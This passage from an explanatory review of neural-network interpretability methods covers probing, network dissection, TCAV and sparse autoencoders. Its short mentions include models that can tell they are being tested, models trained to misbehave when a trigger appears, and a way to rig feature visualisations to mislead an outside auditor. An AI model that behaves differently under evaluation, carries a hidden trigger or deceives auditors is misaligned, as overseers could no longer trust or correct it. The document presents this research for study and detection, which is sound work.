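| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 |

Features were no more stable with the models' own text than with public text, and usually slightly less so. They were more stable with the models' own text than with collections of instructions and answers, which were unlike anything the models tested on them had been trained to produce. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent of features were shared when the inputs were its own text, compared with between 13 and 22 per cent for the instruction data. Using text from a smaller Pythia model, the figure was 23 per cent, although both models had learned from the same data.

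A model's own text looked better on other measures. Features learned from it gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 text classification comparisons. Cho and colleagues treat frequent activity on random strings of tokens as a sign that a feature is spurious, and fewer features showed such activity in five of seven models.

Self-generated samples may not be varied enough. The texts from Gemma 2B began with only 0.4 per cent of the tokens in its vocabulary, and Cho and colleagues suggest sampling more randomly. They did not test chat models. For ordinary language models, a broad public corpus therefore seems at least as good a starting point. Self-generated data may be more useful for models in fields such as biology, where suitable public data can be scarce.

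*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that as the amount of activation data grows, the usual quality scores level off early, while the features become more reproducible. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same features.

### Inputs designed by an optimiser

Feature visualisation needs no dataset at all. As the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems describes it, the investigator

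1. starts with an image of random noise
2. calculates how changing each pixel would affect the chosen unit's activation
3. nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation
4. repeats this, often thousands of times.

For units in later layers, the result can show recognisable objects. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) cites a similar attempt from 2018 on a small model that combined images and language.

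If we apply the method to the example network's output, starting from (0.2, 0.4), each step raises both inputs equally because the output depends only on their sum. The inputs stop at (0.4, 0.6), where the output reaches its maximum of 1. Starting from (0.5, 0.1) leads to (0.7, 0.3). Neither result has an input that is fully on, so it would be hard to guess "exactly one input is on" from them.

With images, the plain method often produces fine, repetitive patterns that mean nothing to people, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images and adjust those constraints until the results make sense. Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that such images can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm that a network has learned human concepts, because researchers chose the procedure for the intelligible pictures it produces. No one has conclusively shown that the discarded patterns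 play no part when the network processes real photographs.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a model can make its visualisations display anything. They added a few units to Inception v1, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5 per cent accuracy. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they replaced the visualisations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A developer could use this trick to mislead an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues think this may rarely be plausible.

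Their test of an unmodified Inception v1 is more relevant to most investigators. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. But in the first two thirds of the layers, a class's synthetic image and photographs of that class produced activations about as dissimilar as those produced by photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

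The inputs that activate a unit most and least also do not determine its response to other inputs. Over inputs between 0 and 1, h2 and a unit that computes half the sum of the inputs both have their highest value, 1, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0). At (1, 0), however, h2 is 0 and the other unit is 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee that one can tell whether another input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so a visualisation may still be a useful hint. They recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside real examples.

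### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Even with a perfect probe dataset, activations could mislead an investigator, because they reflect the structure of the inputs as well as that of the model. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued this in a 2025 post titled *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. Methods that study one layer in isolation tend to find features of the activations.

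In their simplest example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats x and y as unrelated, but its activations still trace out the curve, so an investigator might mistake the curve for something the model had learned.

Another example is a model that represents red and blue squares and circles. If later layers use colour and shape separately, the model's features are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and two of them are active for each object. A sparse autoencoder with four features will instead learn "red square", "red circle" and so on, because then only one is active for each object. We cannot tell from the activations alone which description matches the model.

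The example network has this problem even with all four inputs. Its output depends only on h1 − 2·h2, the direction (1, −2). But the activations have about 13 times as much variance along the perpendicular direction (2, 1), which has no effect on the output. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which data varies most, would pick almost exactly (2, 1).

Several commenters thought the title overstated its claim. One suggested changing a feature while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. The authors replied that a direction close to one of the model's features could also pass this test, and that it is often unclear what the output should be. Another commenter argued that knowing a model represents red squares would be valuable even if the model breaks the concept down differently. The authors answered that the same defence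 would apply to the raw units, which describe the activations perfectly, and that the whole task is to work out which combinations the model uses.

A third commenter pointed out that gradients reveal the right direction in one of the post's toy examples. This works for the example network too. A small increase in h1 raises the output by the same amount, and a small increase in h2 lowers it by twice as much, so the gradient is (1, −2) on any input. The post favours methods that use gradient information and also proposes decomposing the weights directly.

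Weights alone are not enough either, as another comment explains. However well we know the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, we cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Ahmed's experiment with renumbered outputs illustrates the difficulty. The authors agree that their argument is not conclusive, and the commenters mostly accept that we must eventually look at what later layers do. The remaining dispute is largely about whether studying one layer at a time is a useful first step.

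### Repeating the analysis on an unlike dataset

An investigator can catch many of these mistakes by running the same analysis on two very different datasets and keeping only the findings that hold in both. In the example network, the claim "h1 detects that both inputs are on" fits the first probe dataset in the table but not the second, while "h1 counts the inputs that are on" fits both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, and their BERT results suggest that most patterns found in one dataset will not hold in the others. For 915 common tokens, they checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. Within a single corpus, between 23 and 30 per cent of the pairs of unit and token showed such a trend, but only about 1.6 per cent showed it in the same direction in all four corpora. That is still far more than the 0.06 per cent we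 would expect if the corpora were unrelated, so some of BERT's directions have a consistent meaning.

The datasets need to differ from each other. The two Wikipedia corpora agreed on about 11 per cent of pairs, more than any other two corpora, so using both would have been a weaker test. The investigator should also repeat the analysis on the same dataset with a new random seed. If only 30 per cent of an autoencoder's features survive a change of seed, a similar figure after a change of corpus is weak evidence that the corpus made a difference.

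A finding can be true even if it fails on the second dataset. For example, the refusal direction matters in chats, but web text may contain too few relevant cases. Similarly, no input in the example network's second probe dataset can activate h2. In such cases, the investigator can keep the finding but limit it to the kind of input that supports it.

The check will miss some mistakes because two datasets can share the same misleading structure. In both of the small probe datasets, the example network's activations vary more along (2, 1) than along (1, −2), so the check would keep (2, 1), which has no effect on the output. The investigator has to change the activations to expose this error, for example by adding 2 to h1 and 1 to h2 and seeing that the output stays the same.

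## Starting from a concept and looking for it in the model

Even with well-chosen inputs, an investigator has only lists of activations and still needs to connect them to something people can name. One approach is to pick a concept first, such as "snow" or "noun", then collect inputs labeled with where it occurs and look for a part of the model that responds in the same places.

### Matching units to labelled pixels

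Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for every unit in the layers they studied of several image classifiers. They merged existing datasets into one called Broden, whose labels cover 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". In the convolutional layers of these classifiers, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its activations form a coarse map. The procedure for one unit has five steps:

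1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure how well the marked pixels overlap with the labelled pixels across the images.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest overlap, provided that the overlap exceeds 0.04.

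The overlap score, intersection over union, is

score = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

If the unit covers 400 pixels, the concept covers 500 and they share 150, then together they cover 400 + 500 − 150 = 750 pixels, and the score is 150/750 = 0.2.

A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because the threshold in step 2 limits how high a score can go. Suppose sky fills 10 per cent of all pixels, and a unit marks 0.5 per cent of all pixels, every one of them sky. The unit still scores only 0.5/10 = 0.05. According to Bau and colleagues, changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank.

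*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar procedure to VGG-16, a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar". Its activation alone could separate aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

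A label doesn't show that the network relies on the unit, so the 2020 paper also reports the effect of switching units off. For "ski resort", the four units that lowered accuracy most when switched off detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With the 20 most important units off, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, which is close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed.

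People usually agreed with Network Dissection's labels in late layers and often disagreed in early ones. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, human raters accepted 71 per cent of its labels for interpretable units, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden's limited range of simple colours and textures.

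*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks, even one that people would recognise at once. A low score therefore doesn't show that a unit is meaningless. Any method that starts from a list of concepts has this problem.

### Rotating the axes

We would learn little about units by finding ones that match concepts if any other direction matched concepts just as well. Bau and colleagues tested whether this was so by rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, replacing its 256 units with 256 random combinations of them at right angles to one another. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs need not change.

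We can do the same to the example network with

r1 = 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2

r2 = −0.8·h1 + 0.6·h2

output = −r1 − 2·r2

The outputs are still 0, 1, 1 and 0. But h2 was nonzero only when both inputs were on, whereas r1 and r2 are both nonzero whenever any input is on.

In AlexNet, the rotation reduced the number of different concepts that matched a unit by 80 per cent, without any loss of accuracy. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. The network's own units therefore matched more concepts than arbitrary directions would. In BERT, by contrast, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in units. A likely reason is that BERT's residual stream, unlike AlexNet's layers, has no preferred axes.

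The rotated layer still contains the same information, so Network Dissection can miss a concept simply because a combination of units represents it, rather than a single unit. Training choices may have a similar effect. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent, but far fewer units matched concepts. They suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

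### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

Network Dissection labeled one unit of a ResNet-18 scene classifier "bullring". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combined Broden's labels into logical formulas and found that the unit responds to sports fields in general, though not to football fields. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, joins each to every other concept with "and", "or" or "and not", keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats.

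A formula can improve the score. Suppose the 500-pixel concept in the earlier example is "water". The other figures are also invented, but Mu and Andreas found the final formula for a real unit.

| Label | Pixels labelled | Shared with the unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 500 | 150 | 0.20 |
| water or river | 700 | 270 | 0.33 |
| (water or river) and not blue | 450 | 260 | 0.44 |

Across the 512 units in ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, the average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some rise was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a short one. Inspecting 128 randomly chosen units by hand was more informative. Of these, 69 per cent had a formula that described something coherent, and 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things.

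The formulas can also point to concepts missing from the list. Mu and Andreas interpret "cradle or bus or fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, though a person still had to look at the images to think of rails.

They also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One unit was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". The better a formula described a unit in this network, the less accurate the network was when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60), perhaps because some units that are easy to describe just follow crude rules. In the image classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31).

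The search can miss the best formula because it discards most candidates early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds a formula with the highest score up to a fixed length, usually three concepts. The algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the score that each partial formula could reach, and drops those that cannot beat the best lower limit so far. On Broden, the usual search returned a different formula from this algorithm for 9 per cent of units in ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet.

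The scores changed little. For the ResNet units whose formula changed, the average rose from 0.073 to 0.077. The formulas' wording matters more, because some formulas contain claims that the dataset can't test. One described a unit as responding to "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room". This suggests that ball pits in dining rooms don't activate the unit, but the dataset has none. "(Flower and not dining room) or ball pit" has exactly the same score and avoids the untested claim.

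All these labels describe only a unit's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) sorts each unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each range, so together the formulas cover more of what the unit does.

### Training a probe

A probe can find a concept that lies along a direction between units. It is a small classifier, trained separately while the model's own weights stay fixed:

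1. Collect inputs labelled for the concept, for example words labelled by part of speech.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations h in one layer.
3. Use some of the examples to train a classifier that predicts the label from h.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining examples, and compare this with always guessing the most common label.

The simplest choice is a linear probe, which has the form

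prediction = g(W·h + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and g turns the scores into probabilities.

High probe accuracy shows that the information can be read out of the activations. In the example network, the rule "2·h1 + h2 is greater than 3.5" determines without error whether both inputs are on. When only one input is on, no probe can determine which one, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations.

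A model may not use a concept that a probe can read out. The successful probe reads along (2, 1), the direction that has no effect on the output. The rule "h2 is greater than 0.5" is just as accurate, but changing h2 does affect the output, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether what a probe reads affects the output. In a larger model, as Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the concept, such as word frequency.

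### Control tasks

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check this. For a part-of-speech probe, they give every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label.

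selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose that probe A scores 95 per cent on the real task and 60 per cent on the control task, while probe B scores 96 and 93 per cent. Probe B is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 3 points, compared with 35 for probe A. Probe B could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising words, so its result is weaker evidence about the model.

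Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast with ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 per cent and a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had almost the same accuracy, 97.3 per cent, but a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. They may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

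Later work questions what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task looks nothing like language, because a word such as "love" always has the same label, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5 per cent on the control task and was the worst of those compared by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A model's activations normally identify the word, which is most of what the control task requires.

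Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks, along with simple probes and the comparison with random weights described earlier. These checks make it less likely that the probe's accuracy comes from its own training rather than from information in the model, but they do not show that the model uses that information.

### Removing the information

To test for use, an investigator can delete the information and see whether the output gets worse. If a probe reads a concept along direction w, the following formula removes everything that lies along it:

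new h = h − (h·w / w·w)·w

In the example network, removing the directions used by the two accurate probes for "both inputs are on" has opposite results. Removing the direction (2, 1) changes the activations for two active inputs from (2, 1) to (0, 0), and those for one active input from (1, 0) to (0.2, −0.4). No probe can then tell "both on" from "none on", but the outputs are still 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the network can produce the correct outputs without that distinction. Removing h2 makes the output for two active inputs wrong, as we saw earlier, even though a probe can still tell from h1 alone when both are on.

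To remove leftover information, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed its directions, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

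| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

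Probes detected the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not a useful guide to how much removing a property affected word prediction.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, removing the starts of phrases lowered the score by 0.8 points and removing the ends lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to some extent. Barez and colleagues add that an unchanged output does not prove that the model didn't use the removed information, since it may have another copy or another way to reach the same answer.

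The first row of the table has a different problem. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions from activations with only 768 coordinates, and deleting random directions was almost as harmful. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. Mean projection needs only one direction per label:

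w = average activations for this label − average activations for all other labels

LEACE is a related method that mathematically guarantees no linear probe can detect the concept after its removal. The table shows word prediction after each removal, with the random control in brackets.

| Method | Grammatical relations (%) | Detailed part of speech (%) | Broad part of speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
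| Repeated removal | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

Repeated removal failed the control in two of the three cases, because deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones. The newer methods passed in all three. BERT appears to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers its performance by 7 to 15 points instead of eliminating nearly all of it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the tests on phrase boundaries because the original data was unavailable.

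### Asking whether a concept affects a particular answer

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how a concept affects one of a network's outputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises doctors, where we may want to know whether the concept "woman" matters. The investigator collects photographs of women and a set of random photographs, records the activations of both in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. If w is the classifier's list of weights, the concept's direction is

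v = w / (length of w)

which points at right angles to the boundary, towards the photographs of women. For each photograph of a doctor, the investigator then calculates

sensitivity = (gradient of the "doctor" score with respect to the activations) · v

A positive sensitivity means that moving the activations slightly towards "woman" would raise the "doctor" score. The TCAV score is the share of doctor photographs with positive sensitivity, so 80 out of 100 gives a score of 0.8.

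A high score may be meaningless, because even a direction chosen at random can get one. In the example network, the gradient of the output with respect to (h1, h2) is always (1, −2), so any given direction has the same sensitivity on every input and scores either 0 or 1. The investigator therefore repeats the calculation many times with different random photographs, and also with random collections of photographs in place of the concept's examples. The concept counts as relevant only if its scores differ from the random ones by more than chance would explain.

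According to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, nobody has to know the concepts when the network is trained, because an investigator can define one afterwards with a set of examples. This suits a model with an unknown history. But the answer depends on the examples, including those that do not show the concept. Take "both inputs are on" in the example network:

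| Contrast | Direction | Sensitivity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Both on against none on | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Both on against one on | (1, 1) | −1 |

The directions here are not scaled to length 1, which doesn't affect the sign. The concept seems irrelevant in the first row and harmful to the output in the second. Both results are correct, but they measure different things.

### Simple directions in recent models

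The same dependence on examples has caused problems in research on whether language models can tell they are being tested. Researchers usually take a model's average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract its average activations on prompts that look like ordinary use. They then score how well the resulting direction separates new prompts of the two kinds, and compare scores across models.

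Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six phrasings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, probe scores rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15. The correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and both results fall within this range.

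Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends were not noise. When Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items, each wording gave much the same trend on both halves. Directions from the same wording but different items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Noël recommends many wordings, since more test items would barely help.

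Also, style alone is often enough to separate the evaluation items in the standard test set from the ordinary ones, because the evaluation items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the ordinary items are real requests from users. A direction with no information about evaluation still achieved a substantial part of the published scores. These problems make the method a poor way to compare models, but they don't show that models cannot detect tests.

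Simple directions can still work well as detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The researchers took the activations for answering "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous and subtracted those for answering "no". The resulting direction scored triggered inputs higher than ordinary ones in more than 99 per cent of pairs, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers attributed this to the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction could therefore detect triggered inputs without representing danger.

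Simple methods can detect concepts better than more elaborate ones. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Barez and colleagues list among the tests of such methods, directions made by subtracting averages detected concepts better than the features of sparse autoencoders. The simple method has one advantage in this comparison, which is that it starts with labelled examples of the concept. An autoencoder has to find its features without labels, but it may find one that nobody had thought to look for.

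### Generating the list of concepts

A longer list of concepts makes an investigator less likely to overlook something. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for human-labelled images. The investigator enters any concepts, a separate model marks where they occur in the images, and the search for logical formulas proceeds as before. The labels now depend on how well that model recognises each concept, and someone still has to think of the concepts.

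Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, automated that step as well. Their system, Atlas, produced hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label any passage with these concepts and applied it to over a trillion tokens. Guide Labs, the company where the team works, used the labels to train its language model, Steerling-8B, to make predictions through the named concepts. The team did not use Atlas to explain a model that had already been trained.

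An investigator could still use such a list on a finished model by labelling a public corpus and training one probe per concept. If a meaningless probe passes a test one time in 1,000, testing 33,000 probes would produce about 33 false discoveries, so the investigator would need a stricter test or a second dataset. The list would also include only concepts that the documents discuss. Even Steerling-8B, which was trained with these labels from the start, has a separate part for information that the named concepts do not cover.

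## Starting from a part of the model and finding a name for it

An investigator who doesn't know which concepts to look for can divide a layer's activations into parts and then look for a name for each part. Units are the obvious parts. But if features overlap in the same units, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the investigator has to find directions instead. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder.

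### Dividing activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer. The investigator trains it to reproduce the activations of the model under study. The basic version is

f = relu(E·h + b)

reconstruction = D·f

loss = squared distance between h and the reconstruction + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activations h into a longer list f, where each entry is the strength of one feature. Each column of the decoder, D, is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the columns, each weighted by its feature's strength. Training adjusts E, b and D to lower the loss, and the investigator chooses λ.

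Because f is longer than h, the autoencoder could reproduce h perfectly with features that mean nothing. The sparsity term, the last part of the loss, adds a penalty for every active feature, so training favours directions that account for each activation with only a few features. Each column of D has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

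For the example network, two features are enough:

f1 = relu(h1 − 2·h2), with direction (1, 0)

f2 = relu(2.24·h2), with direction (0.89, 0.45)

| Inputs | h1, h2 | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both on | 2, 1 | 0 | 2.24 |

The reconstruction is exact in every row. It would also be exact if we used h1 and h2 as the features, but the strengths would then sum to 3 instead of 2.24 when both inputs are on. The sparsity term therefore favours f1 and f2, which also happen to have simple meanings ("exactly one input is on" and "both inputs are on"). We can hope for simple meanings like these, but they are not guaranteed. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training does not reward an autoencoder for having features that people can understand.

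The sparsity term makes every active feature come out slightly too weak, because the loss is lowest at a − λ/2 when the feature's correct strength is a. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the term. They keep the k largest entries of f, often a few dozen, and set the rest to zero.

Sparse autoencoders fail in several known ways:

- Dead features are never active, so they contribute nothing.
- Split features divide one concept among them. A larger autoencoder might replace "punctuation" with separate features for commas, full stops and brackets, and it is unclear which version is right.
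- Absorbed features are silent in cases where they should be active. Suppose one feature stands for words beginning with "s" and another for the word "snake", with perpendicular directions. Representing "snake" with both at strength 1 costs 2. If the autoencoder adds the first direction to the second, one feature does the job at a cost of 1.41, and the "s" feature stays silent on "snake".

Absorption also happens in the example network. Someone who saw f1 active for (0, 1) and (1, 0) might label it "an input is on", but f1 is inactive when both inputs are on because the direction of f2 already includes that information.

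The loss also doesn't determine a unique set of features. Two features with the same direction and a strength of 1 each give the same reconstruction and the same loss as one feature with a strength of 2. This helps explain why most of the features in Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders changed with the random seed. A list of features from a single run is one of several that would fit about as well, but an investigator can train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur.

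Two variants change what the autoencoder reconstructs. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a step in the computation and not just a state. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers, or for two models, so a feature that persists from layer to layer appears only once in the set.

### Writing and testing labels automatically

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers at OpenAI automated the work in 2023, at first for the units of GPT-2:

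1. Run the model on a large collection of text and find the passages where a feature is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, which writes a label.
3. Give the label, but not the activations, to a second language model, which predicts how active the feature will be on each token of other passages.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

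If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2, and the second model predicts 0, 0, 8 and 0, the score is 0.94.

Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so later versions use simpler tasks. In detection, the second model identifies which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is usually how often the model rates a correct example above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

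A label can do well on these tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and 90 of those 100 fit the label "contracts". If the collection has 600 passages about contracts, the feature is inactive on 510 of them.

precision = 90/100 = 0.9

recall = 90/600 = 0.15

The label fits nine in ten of the passages that activate the feature, but the feature misses 85 per cent of the passages about contracts. Perhaps the feature stands only for rental contracts. Detection is unlikely to reveal the mistake if the inactive passages are a random sample. Of the 99,900 inactive passages, 510 are about contracts, so a sample of 100 would contain about 0.5 of them on average. With 100 active and 100 inactive passages, the label would sort about 95 per cent correctly.

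To find the missed cases, the investigator has to start from the label, find passages about contracts or have a language model write some, and check whether the feature is active on them. The overlap score from Network Dissection counts both false alarms and misses. Here it would be 90/(100 + 600 − 90), or about 0.15.

Even a label that passes in both directions describes only when a feature is active. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers warned that a label can score well by describing something that merely correlates with what the feature does, so it may fail on different data. Intervening on the feature provides better evidence of what it does. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an active feature that they had labelled "Texas". When they suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento"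 instead of "Austin".

In the example network, the label "both inputs are on" has perfect precision and recall for f2. But f2 lies along (2, 1), the direction that has no effect on the output, so setting f2 to zero changes nothing. Setting f1 to zero when one input is on changes the output from 1 to 0. Both labels are accurate, but on these inputs only f1 affects the output.

AxBench, the benchmark on which subtracting averages detected concepts better than autoencoders did, tests labels in two ways. The labels were written by a language model for autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. In the first test, another language model writes texts with and without each labeled concept, and the benchmark measures how well the feature separates them. In the second, the benchmark amplifies the feature while the Gemma model writes, then grades whether the concept appears. Autoencoder features did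 poorly on both tests. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for getting it into the text.

Some of these failures may be due to the labels. A feature for rental contracts labeled "contracts" would miss most of the test texts even if it represented rental contracts perfectly. Other researchers have replied that autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering a model's output, so the steering half of the comparison is still disputed.

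### Labelling a network with random weights

Perhaps the most important control is to run the whole procedure on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing five versions of each.

| Version | What the model contains |
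|---|---|
| Trained | The finished weights |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices |
| Step 0 | The random weights from which training began |
| Noise control | The finished weights, but with a new random vector each time a token occurs |

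They trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates, with 32 features active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 random features from each autoencoder.

For the largest model, the trained version's fuzzing scores overlapped with those of all three random versions, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random versions about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower label scores than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with model size. This fits earlier work in which label scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

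Random weights can give good scores because the input already has structure. In every version except the noise control, a given token always enters the model as the same vector, so a feature can respond to a single word, which makes it easy to label. Multiplying by random weights preserves this structure. If the input is a sum of a few directions, D·z, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (W·D)·z, a sum of equally few directions. This argument does not cover ReLU, which is nonlinear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random MLPs seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even add to it.

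Features in every layer of the random versions tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of the trained version responded to a wider range. One trained feature was active in phrases about economic development. A feature in a random version was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which shows that a language model can describe a theme when the examples share only a string of letters.

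Label scores can also fail to reveal a bad autoencoder. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders with only twice as many features as coordinates and 4 active at a time. These were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their label scores were similar.

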